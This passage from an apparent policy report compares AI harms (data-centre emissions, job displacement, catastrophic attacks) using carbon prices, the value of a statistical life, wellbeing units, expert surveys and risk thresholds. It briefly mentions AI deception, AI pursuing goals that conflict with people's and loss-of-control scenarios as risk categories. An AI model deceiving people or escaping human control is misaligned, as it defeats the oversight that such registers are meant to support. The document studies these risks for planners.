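This is only about 2% of the electricity AI-focused data centres use. Companies don't disclose what the other 98% is for. Training probably accounts for a small part of it, since one of the largest models, Grok 4, reportedly took 0.31 TWh to train. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that runs in the background of other services, such as search summaries, advertising and social media feeds.

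AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more electricity than chatbots. Ritchie estimates that a demanding agent task could take 100 Wh, so someone who runs 24 a day would use 2.4 kWh. If a hypothetical 100 million people did this every day, they would use about 88 TWh a year.

The median prompt is a poor basis for estimating total energy use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one agent task uses 100 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 1.24 Wh, about five times as much. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the average. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but a national estimate must include the heavy ones.

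### From electricity to dollars

Suppose AI data centres use 500 TWh a year, slightly more than the IEA's projection for 2030 implies. If each kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $190 of damage, the calculation is:

500 billion kWh × 0.4 kg = 200 million tonnes

200 million tonnes × $190 = $38 billion a year

The $190 is an assumed social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the future damage from one more tonne. It depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives future people. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1,000 of damage in a century counts as $138 today, compared with about $8 at 5%.

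The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 400–600 TWh | $30–46 billion |
| Grid intensity | 0.3–0.5 kg per kWh | $29–48 billion |
| Carbon price | $50–340 per tonne | $10–68 billion |

*Illustrative ranges.*

The estimated damage ranges from $6 billion if all three assumptions are low to $102 billion if all are high. The carbon price accounts for about two thirds of this 17-fold range on a log scale, so better electricity meters would do little to narrow it.

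For a single data centre, the carbon intensity of the grid can matter more. Microsoft's site in Boydton, Virginia, used more than 3 TWh in a year, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. Using 3 TWh would cause about 150,000 tonnes of emissions at 0.05 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is possible with mostly wind or nuclear power, and 2.85 million tonnes at 0.95 kilograms, which is typical of coal.

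### Average and marginal power

The 0.4 kilograms is roughly the average for the electricity that data centres use now. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* gives the IEA's breakdown of this electricity as 30% coal, 27% renewables, 26% gas and 15% nuclear. At 0.95 kilograms for coal and 0.45 for gas, the average is 0.40.

A government deciding whether to approve a new data centre needs the marginal grid intensity, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour from the extra generation the data centre would cause. The IEA expects renewables to meet nearly half of data centres' additional demand. If gas met the rest, the marginal intensity would be about 0.23 kilograms, and 500 TWh of new demand would do $21 billion of damage. If existing coal plants ran longer to meet all of it, the damage would be $90 billion. The estimate therefore depends almost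 as much on grid intensity as on the carbon price.

Neither method companies use to report emissions from electricity measures how much a data centre's demand adds to emissions. The location-based method uses the grid's average emissions per unit of electricity, and the market-based method depends on the company's contracts for electricity or certificates. A contract that pays for a new wind farm may reduce emissions, but buying certificates from an old one may have no effect on them.

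### Water, air and electricity bills

The harm from water use depends on where the water is taken, unlike the harm from carbon dioxide. To use invented figures, a data centre that consumes a million cubic metres a year takes 0.1% of the water in a river basin with a billion cubic metres available, but 10% in a basin with 10 million. A company's global total is therefore not enough to estimate the harm. Microsoft reports that it consumed 8.2 billion litres of water in 2025, 48% of it from areas with high water stress.

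Companies also pay for projects that restore water supplies. According to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), Google's projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, about 78% of its freshwater consumption. These projects help a town short of water only if they are in the same basin. Cooling data centres with air instead of water saves water but can use more electricity, so a company may reduce local harm while increasing its emissions.

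On-site gas generators add air pollution. According to the IEA, 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers face long waits for grid connections. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which can damage people's lungs, so the harm depends on how many people live downwind. Companies are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and Kauf (2026) shows in *Key questions on energy and AI* that all but two of these sites lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city of 100,000 or more people. Not all of them will burn gas on site, but an analyst should estimate the health damage separately for each one that does.

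Data centres can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. A grid with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and annual sales of 10 TWh would need to recover 10 cents of those costs per kilowatt-hour. If data centres bought another 2 TWh and the grid had spare capacity, that would fall to 8.3 cents. If the grid had to spend another $400 million a year on power lines and plants to supply them, it would rise to 11.7 cents. Kauf compares prices and demand across American states, Europe and Asia from 2019 to 2024 and concludes that rising demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. The risk of higher bills is greatest where data centres are concentrated. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie.

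### Rebound effects and claimed savings

Efficiency gains don't guarantee lower emissions, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. The IEA reports that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If each task used a tenth of the energy, that growth would require 15 times as many tasks, or a shift to more energy-intensive ones such as video generation.

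Google's figures show the same pattern. The energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025. This is weak evidence about the size of the rebound, because people would probably have used more AI anyway as it improved. Still, efficiency gains alone don't justify projecting lower emissions.

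AI can also reduce emissions elsewhere. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, writes that nine Google products helped others cut their emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, about three times Google's own emissions. But that comparison leaves out some of Google's emissions. The estimated cut is 2.2 times Alphabet's full market-based total of 18.8 million tonnes, and 1.3 times its location-based total of 31.2 million.

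The figure of 41 million tonnes also depends on what people would have done otherwise. If a driver would have chosen the efficient route without Google Maps, the app saved nothing. The figure also includes savings from thermostats and route planning, which would be largely the same if Google had never released a chatbot, so they don't meaningfully offset a chatbot's emissions.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if people overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. These effects could roughly cancel out, so it is not yet clear whether AI will indirectly raise or lower emissions. The register should include only savings with a stated baseline.

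### When to add a probability

A range of totals is enough for last year's emissions. It is nearly enough for 2030 too, because companies have already started building many of the data centres that will be running by then. The IEA's scenarios for data centres' electricity use that year are all within about 100 TWh of its central projection of 950 TWh. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports a slightly newer IEA projection of about 1,000 TWh. If the 70% rise in emissions and the growth in electricity use to 1,000 TWh both start from 2025, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by nearly a fifth.

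The IEA's scenarios for data centre electricity demand in 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 TWh, but the IEA doesn't assign probabilities to them. A company deciding whether to build a power station that would last for decades needs those probabilities, and a panel of forecasters could estimate them. If the station would make money only when demand exceeded 1,500 TWh, the panel could estimate the chance of that directly.

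A local grid failure is a discrete event, so estimating its expected damage requires a probability as well as a cost. The IEA warns that an AI data centre's server load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which can strain a grid without enough batteries. To use invented figures, suppose a cluster of data centres raises the yearly chance of a regional blackout from 0.5% to 0.8%, and a blackout would cost $2 billion. That increase of 0.3 percentage points adds $6 million a year in expected losses, which belong in a separate entry from emissions.

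| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Power stations burn more fuel to supply AI data centres worldwide |
| Likelihood | Practically 100% |
| Electricity use | 500 TWh a year; range 400–600 |
| Emissions | 200 million tonnes a year; range 120–300 million |
| Climate damage | $38 billion a year at $190 a tonne; $10–68 billion at $50–340 |
| Baseline | No AI data centres; subtract any other computing that AI replaces |
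| Left out | Making and scrapping hardware; water, air pollution and electricity prices, which need local entries |

A register covering only one country's data centres would have much smaller figures. The 2 TWh in the earlier national example causes 600,000 to 1 million tonnes of emissions a year. At $190 a tonne, that is $114 million to $190 million of damage. Most of that damage would fall on people in other countries, so the government also has to decide whether to count it.

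## Ranking gradual and catastrophic harms together

A government that has estimated all three entries in its register still has to divide its money and attention between them. The estimates are in different units (deaths, lost earnings and tonnes of carbon dioxide), so ranking them requires deciding how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to rank AI risks. It is the full report of the 272-expert Delphi study whose severity scale appeared earlier. The report is useful evidence of what specialists worry about, but its definition of a catastrophe is too loose for ranking job loss against a biological attack.

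### The study of 272 experts

The experts came from 37 countries and rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, for the five years to late 2030. They gave ratings and reasons in three Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

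Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some panels were much smaller than others. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus the two that cover job loss and emissions.

| Risk | Experts | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
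| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | More than 11% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | More than 12% | 12% |

*Averages across experts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

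Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave lower estimates for every risk with mitigation, but all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. In their comments, experts argued that inequality is deeply rooted in economic systems and that large models will keep consuming energy whatever inexpensive measures governments take.

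The experts also rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to these risks, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries. They gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

The order of the risks depends on the measure. False information is in the top five by average severity, but some risks outside the top five, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's, have a higher chance of catastrophe. Average severity scores the levels from 1 to 5, so a risk certain to be "substantial" gets a 3, as does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. When the researchers asked all the experts to pick their three biggest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

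### How much weight the percentages can bear

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their estimates. The participants are specialists in AI risk with no established record as forecasters, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as they did in the 2022 tournament. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Of 826 experts invited through trackable channels, 20% completed the survey. About 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America.

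The small panels also make close comparisons unreliable. If one of the 34 environmental experts changed their answer from 0% to 50%, the average would rise by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the averages for environmental harm and inequality.

The 18 probabilities also should not be combined as if the risks were independent, because the same event can belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The researchers did not ask for this overall probability and warn readers not to infer it.

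### The $100 billion line

On the study's scale, a financial loss becomes catastrophic at $100 billion. The researchers had planned to use $10 billion, but raised the threshold after a trial run because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

The new threshold of $100 billion is still low. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so the threshold is less than a thousandth of one year's output, and the loss can build up over five years. One participant objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, that would count as catastrophic on the scale, even if society were flourishing.

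Both gradual entries in the imaginary register also exceed the threshold. The 3.6 million displaced workers lose $302 billion in earnings, three times the threshold, although the unemployment rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. If AI data centres' worldwide electricity use rose steadily from 155 TWh in 2025 to 500 TWh in 2030, it would cause about $124 billion in climate damage over the five years, assuming emissions of 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and damage of $190 per tonne.

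So if the experts had taken the dollar figure literally, 11% and 12% would look much too low. But the scale also describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse" and catastrophic environmental damage as "continental-scale devastation", and the same percentages look high against those descriptions. The averages may mix answers to two different questions. For example, if one expert in ten used the dollar figure and answered 90%, while the rest used the verbal descriptions and answered 3%, the average would be about 12%, even though no expert believed the risk was close to that.

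The experts estimated that, with pragmatic mitigations, unemployment, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks each had an 11–12% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the three are equally likely to cause comparable disasters, but the study is better evidence that many specialists think gradual harms belong on the same list as sudden ones.

### What a death is worth

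The study's scale puts a million deaths and a $100 billion loss on the same level. If the two were equally bad, each death would be equivalent to a $100,000 loss, which is far less than the value governments usually place on a life.

Many governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life would be $10 million, which is roughly what American agencies have used in recent years. At that value, a million deaths are as bad as a $10 trillion loss.

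The mismatch is largest at the top of the scale. "Substantial" starts at one death or $1 million, and "severe" at 100 deaths or $100 million, so each implies $1 million per death. At "catastrophic", the implied value falls to $100,000 per death, which makes it easiest for purely financial harms to reach the level that attracts the most attention. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

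The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, so it may not apply to an event that kills a million people at once and destroys the hospitals and governments that survivors need. It also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. An analyst who used local values would therefore count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss, which many people find unacceptable. A register that covers several countries can avoid this by using one value for everyone, though someone must still choose that value.

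### Three entries on one money scale

Suppose the government wants to compare the harms that AI will cause over the next five years, including later losses that result from events in that period. All the figures are illustrative, and the labour and emissions figures come from the earlier worked examples.

AI adds a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that does $2 trillion of damage to property and output. Over five years, the chance is about 5%. There is an 80% chance that AI displaces 3.6 million workers, who lose $302 billion in earnings. Data-centre emissions are certain and do $38 billion of damage a year. The expected losses are:

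Catastrophe: 5% × $2 trillion = $100 billion

Job displacement: 80% × $302 billion = $242 billion

Emissions: 5 × $38 billion = $190 billion

The catastrophe ranks last, but this ranking doesn't count deaths. If it kills a million people and each death counts as a $10 million loss, the total damage rises to $12 trillion and the expected loss to about $600 billion, which ranks it first.

The analyst should then value deaths in the other entries in the same way. In the earlier example, displacement might cause about 5,400 deaths over five years among men who had held their jobs for a long time. With an 80% chance of displacement, that adds $43 billion, for a total of $285 billion. The emissions figure shouldn't change, because the carbon price is already supposed to include deaths from a hotter climate.

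The table shows how easily the order changes.

| Assumptions | Catastrophe | Job displacement | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added value for deaths | $100 billion | **$242 billion** | $190 billion |
| $10 million per death | **$600 billion** | $285 billion | $190 billion |
| $10 million per death, and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe | $60 billion | **$285 billion** | $190 billion |
| No added value for deaths, and carbon at $340 a tonne | $100 billion | $242 billion | **$340 billion** |

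*Illustrative figures, with the largest in each row in bold.*

Each of the three entries ranks first in at least one row. If the catastrophe has a 1% yearly chance, it ranks first when a death is valued at more than about $3 million. If a death is valued at $10 million, it ranks first when its yearly chance is above about 0.5%. Experts' estimates of catastrophic risks often differ by a factor of ten or more, so someone could easily defend a figure above or below 0.5%.

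The ranking also depends on how broadly a team defines each risk. The catastrophe here covers every kind of AI-enabled disaster. The single attack in the earlier register entry had an average yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000 and would do $500 billion of harm, so its expected loss over five years is only $1.25 billion. A team that split catastrophes into many narrow scenarios but kept job displacement as one entry would push all the catastrophes towards the bottom of the list.

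The two estimates should also cover the same population. Here, the job losses occur in one country with 160 million employees, while the emissions come from data centres worldwide. If that country hosts 40% of the computing, its share of the climate damage is $76 billion. A worldwide register would need to add job losses in every other country, which would probably put displacement well ahead of emissions.

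Finally, these are gross harms. In the earlier example, customers and owners gained $148 billion more than the displaced workers lost. Ranking by net harm, without giving poorer people extra weight, would therefore remove job displacement from the list. This is another reason to record the gains separately.

### Health and wellbeing units

An analyst who doesn't want to put a price on a death can count years of healthy life lost instead. Public health agencies often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend in poor health, weighted by the severity of each condition.

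If the million victims of the catastrophe would each have lived another 40 years, the expected loss is 2 million years of life (5% of 40 million). If the people who die after losing their jobs would each have lived another 20 years, the expected loss from displacement is about 86,000 years. The catastrophe is more than 20 times as bad by this measure, but mainly because DALYs include job loss only when it damages someone's health, so a graduate who never gets to start the career she trained for adds nothing to the total.

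Wellbeing units cover more of the harm. One wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If the victims of the catastrophe would have rated their lives at 7, the expected loss is 14 million WELLBYs. If unemployment lowers life satisfaction by one point, the displaced workers lose about 1.4 million WELLBYs over their 1.8 million years out of work, after allowing for the 80% chance. Deaths add 0.6 million, bringing the total to about 2 million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is therefore about seven times as large.

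But suppose lower pay and status also cost each displaced worker 0.2 points a year for 20 years. This adds 11.5 million WELLBYs, and job displacement becomes almost as bad as the catastrophe. Few surveys are precise enough to tell a lasting loss of 0.2 points from no loss at all, so here the ranking depends on a quantity that nobody has measured for people who lose their jobs to AI. (The points are invented.)

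To use WELLBYs, an analyst must also decide what score makes a life no better than no life. The calculation above uses 0. Using 2 would reduce the loss from each lost year of life from 7 points to 5, and the catastrophe's total from 14 million to 10 million. For emissions, an analyst would need to model how warming affects people's health and happiness over centuries. WELLBYs are therefore most useful as a check on the money scale, particularly for harms to people with low incomes, whose losses look small in dollars.

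### Scoring on several criteria

In multi-criteria ranking, a team scores each risk on several criteria, weights each criterion, and adds up the weighted scores. This keeps different kinds of harm separate until the final sum.

The UK does something similar for emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 National Risk Register, explains that officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They combine these seven scores into an overall impact score. They also rate their confidence in each score and draw lines on the matrix to show the uncertainty.

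The example below uses three criteria and invented scores.

| | Deaths | Economic loss | Environment | Total, weights 50/30/20 | Total, weights 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5 | 5 | 1 | **4.2** | 2.6 |
| Job displacement | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Emissions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.7 | **3.4** |

The catastrophe ranks first if deaths get half the weight, and emissions rank first if the environment gets 60%. Job displacement can't rank first under any weights, because the catastrophe scores higher on all three criteria. Adding a fourth criterion, such as the number of people who lose their livelihoods, could change that, so the ranking depends on the choice of criteria as well as the weights.

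The weights mean little unless the people setting them know what range each scale covers. Decision analysts therefore use swing weighting, which could mean asking officials whether they would rather prevent a rise from zero to a million deaths or one from zero to $2 trillion of damage. Asking only whether deaths matter more than money will nearly always get a yes, without showing how much weight deaths should have. Swing weighting poses the same trade-off as the value of a statistical life, but in terms that some people find easier to discuss.

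Multi-criteria ranking also has the same problems as other scoring scales, including the arithmetic errors that affect risk matrices. The scores describe only how bad each harm would be, so the team still has to account for likelihood. The method works best when one option is better on every criterion, because then nobody needs to agree on weights. When the order depends on the weights, the team should publish the scores on each criterion and say which weights change the order.

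### Time and irreversibility

The catastrophe does most of its damage at once, displaced workers lose earnings for 20 years, and carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. The ranking should use the same discount rate to convert every harm to today's value.

The comparison above uses different discount rates for the two harms. The lost earnings are discounted at 5% a year, while carbon prices near $190 a tonne usually assume about 2%. Using 2% for both would raise the expected loss from job displacement from $242 billion to roughly $300 billion, about 1.6 times the damage from emissions. Using 5% for both could reduce the estimated damage from emissions to $50 billion or less, so the loss from job displacement would be at least about five times as large. Job displacement therefore ranks above emissions at either rate.

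Discounting has a much larger effect on catastrophes that could permanently damage civilisation. At 2% a year, a $1 trillion loss in 500 years counts as about $50 million today. Some people think human extinction is especially bad because it would prevent all future lives, but a discounted total gives those lives almost no weight. The register should list the chance of extinction separately if anyone has estimated it, since no reasonable discount rate will settle the disagreement over how much those lives should count.

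A short time horizon can also make slow harms rank lower. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks global risks by how people rate them for the next two years. "Critical change to Earth systems" fell seven places to 24th in a year, while an economic downturn rose eight places to 11th. Respondents may be just as worried about the planet as before, because rank is relative. But a government that budgeted by this list would move money away from a problem that had hardly changed.

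A government can compensate displaced workers, but nobody can bring back people killed in an attack, and removing carbon dioxide from the air is slow and expensive. This justifies acting earlier on catastrophes and emissions than their expected losses alone would. However, reversibility is easy to misjudge, because a harm that people could repair may still last a lifetime if nobody does. In the American studies of mass layoffs, many of the workers never recovered their earnings.

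A separate column describing what could be undone, by whom and at what cost is clearer than doubling the score of any irreversible harm. For emissions, doubling would count lasting damage twice, since the carbon price already includes centuries of it.

### When one risk causes another

Double counting is hard to avoid when some risks cause others. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert gave "governance failure" a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads to reckless competition and dangerous weapons, which have their own categories. Another gave "lack of transparency" a low rating because its harms appear under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but their ratings aren't comparable. Lost jobs could count under three of the study's categories: inequality and unemployment, power centralization, and the devaluation of human effort.

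Labour disruption is especially likely to cause other harms. In its analysis of chronic risks, the UK Government warns that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people affected by job losses. It adds that lower employment could reduce the tax revenue that pays for services that deal with emergencies. Saeri and colleagues cite a broader argument that ordinary people have influence partly because economies and states need their work. If AI does that work, strikes lose their force and a small group can hold power more easily.

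An analyst can estimate such a link as a change in probability. Suppose rapid job displacement would raise the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 1.2% (both figures are invented), perhaps because more people become willing to support violence. Over five years, that adds about one percentage point to the chance of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cause $12 trillion of damage, rapid displacement adds about $120 billion to the expected loss. Given a 14% chance of rapid displacement, the added expected loss is about $17 billion.

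The analyst should count the $17 billion only once in the total. If the panel that estimated the 1% already took unemployment into account, the $600 billion includes the $17 billion. If the panel assumed a stable labour market, the analyst should add the $17 billion to the catastrophe entry and mention it in the entry for job displacement. When deciding how much to spend on retraining, though, the labour ministry should count it as a benefit of preventing displacement.

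Little direct evidence supports any particular number here. The register can still record the link, show which entry includes the harm, and list the size as "unknown".

### Separate lists for sudden and gradual harms

The UK avoids much of this weighing by listing acute risks, which need an emergency response, separately from chronic ones. According to the UK Government's guide, the 2026 register contains 95 acute scenarios, including AI's effects on existing threats such as cyberattacks. The analysis of chronic risks covers AI as a whole but doesn't score it.

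The division makes sense for the people who have to respond. Emergency planners need to know how many hospital beds and generators to prepare, while a labour ministry needs employment forecasts. Ranking the displacement of clerical workers by AI in the same list as floods and power cuts would help neither.

Even the risks on the acute list aren't fully comparable, because their likelihoods cover two years for malicious attacks and five years for accidents and natural disasters. An attack with a 4% chance over two years would have about a 10% chance over five if the danger stayed constant. The attack falls in the register's 1–5% band, but a flood with the same yearly chance would fall in the 5–25% band. The shorter period makes sense because malicious threats change faster, but anyone comparing an AI-assisted attack with a pandemic should convert both likelihoods to the same number of years.

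The main disadvantage of separate lists is that nobody has to compare them. A finance ministry that pays for both pandemic stockpiles and retraining is weighing a sudden harm against a gradual one, even if nobody writes the comparison down. Problems that belong on both lists can also be overlooked. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) describes AI as bringing "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust, and overlapping risks are difficult to manage from two lists.

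The UK has a third list that could bring them together. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps an AI risk register, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Jarvis, 2026). It covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. A register like this could keep separate methods for sudden and gradual harms and add a short summary listing both side by side.

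### What to show when no single ranking holds

That summary should give each estimate in its own units and state which assumptions would rank each harm first. For the imaginary government, it might look like this.

| | AI-enabled catastrophe | Job displacement | Data-centre emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 5% | 80% | Practically 100% |
| Harm if it happens | 1 million deaths; $2 trillion of damage | 3.6 million workers lose $302 billion | 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |
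| Expected money loss | $100 billion | $242 billion | $190 billion |
| Expected deaths | 50,000 | About 4,300; unknown for some groups | Already in the carbon price |
| Can people undo it? | Not the deaths | Partly, with compensation and retraining | Only slowly and at high cost |
| Gains from the same AI | None | Lower prices and higher profits | Benefits of the computing |
| Comes first if… | A death is worth more than about $3 million | A death is worth less than that, or the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.5% | Deaths have no added value and carbon costs more than $242 a tonne |

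*Illustrative figures. Each condition in the last row keeps the other assumptions at their central values.*

The last row shows that supporters of the catastrophe entry and supporters of the job entry disagree mostly about two numbers, the yearly chance and the value of a death. A minister can ask the forecasters to improve their estimate of the chance, but she has to take responsibility for the value of a death herself. The table should also give a range for each estimate, because the single figure of $302 billion doesn't show that job displacement can have a catastrophic extreme too. In the rapid scenario from the earlier labour entry, which had a 14% chance, 16.8 million workers would lose about $1.4 trillion.

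The government may not need to rank the harms, because it funds measures to reduce them and could rank those measures instead. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so their ranking can't show where spending would do the most good. If nobody knows how to reduce a huge risk, it may deserve less spending, apart from research into possible remedies, than a smaller risk that is cheap to reduce.

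Suppose the government could spend $1 billion on each of three programmes. The first would improve screening of orders for dangerous biological materials and strengthen cyber defences, removing 2% of the catastrophe risk. The second would retrain workers, preventing 2% of the losses from job displacement, and the third would provide clean power, preventing 1% of the emissions. These percentages are invented. The table shows the harm each programme would prevent under the four sets of assumptions used earlier.

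| Assumptions | Screening and cyber defence | Retraining | Clean power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added value for deaths | $2 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $10 million per death | $12 billion | $5.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $10 million per death, and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe | $1.2 billion | $5.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| No added value for deaths, and carbon at $340 a tonne | $2 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.4 billion |

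All three programmes prevent more than $1 billion of harm in every row, so a government with $3 billion can fund them all without agreeing on which harm is worst. If it has only $1 billion, clean power is never the best choice in this example, even in the row where emissions are the largest harm. The best choice is either retraining or preventing a catastrophe, depending on the same two numbers as before.

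## Setting thresholds and checking estimates against events

A government that has chosen its programmes still has to decide when to start, expand or stop them. It can do this by setting a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which it must take a stated action. If officials set the threshold before they see the estimate, they will find it harder to declare an inconvenient result acceptable.

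### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes an American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark for reactor core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year,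 twice the frequency that Rasmussen's team estimated for a core melt.

Regulators can't simply copy one of these limits for AI. If a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day, a limit of one disaster per billion conversations would allow a disaster every day. Limits also differ between industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

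AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work this way. Developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk, but abilities are only one part of risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

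Suppose a government decides that AI may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people. (The limit is invented, and the other figures come from the earlier catastrophe entry.) With AI, each of 10 groups has a 0.7% chance per year of trying. Without AI, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 20,000. AI reaches the limit when:

10 × 0.7% × success rate − 1/20,000 = 1/10,000

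The success rate is then about 0.21%, roughly double the 0.1% without AI. The capability threshold would therefore be the point at which a model doubles attackers' chance of success. A developer could test for this by comparing how well people do harmless versions of the tasks with and without the model.

The catastrophe entry's central estimate of the success rate is 0.2%, just under the threshold. But the average of the simulated probabilities implies that AI adds about 3 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, three times the limit. So the government has to specify whether its limit applies to the central estimate, the average or the upper end of the range.

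A threshold also has to specify which scenarios to add together. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same overall. If they had applied the new limit to each danger separately, a launch could have carried three times the risk. Similarly, an AI developer could divide biological attacks into ten scenarios and find that each is below the limit, even if their combined risk is above it.

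Risk thresholds let a regulator be equally strict about biological attacks and cyberattacks, because it can measure both in expected deaths or dollars. However, they give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are unreliable. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds a threshold might have to notify the regulator or run more tests before releasing the model.

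### What developers' frameworks specify

Few developers specify how much risk they would accept. For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). All 12 scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Low scores are unsurprising, because the criteria come from a demanding standard that draws on industries with decades of experience. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so all of them could do better now.

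OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quantifies severe harm but doesn't set a maximum probability for it. Under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague.

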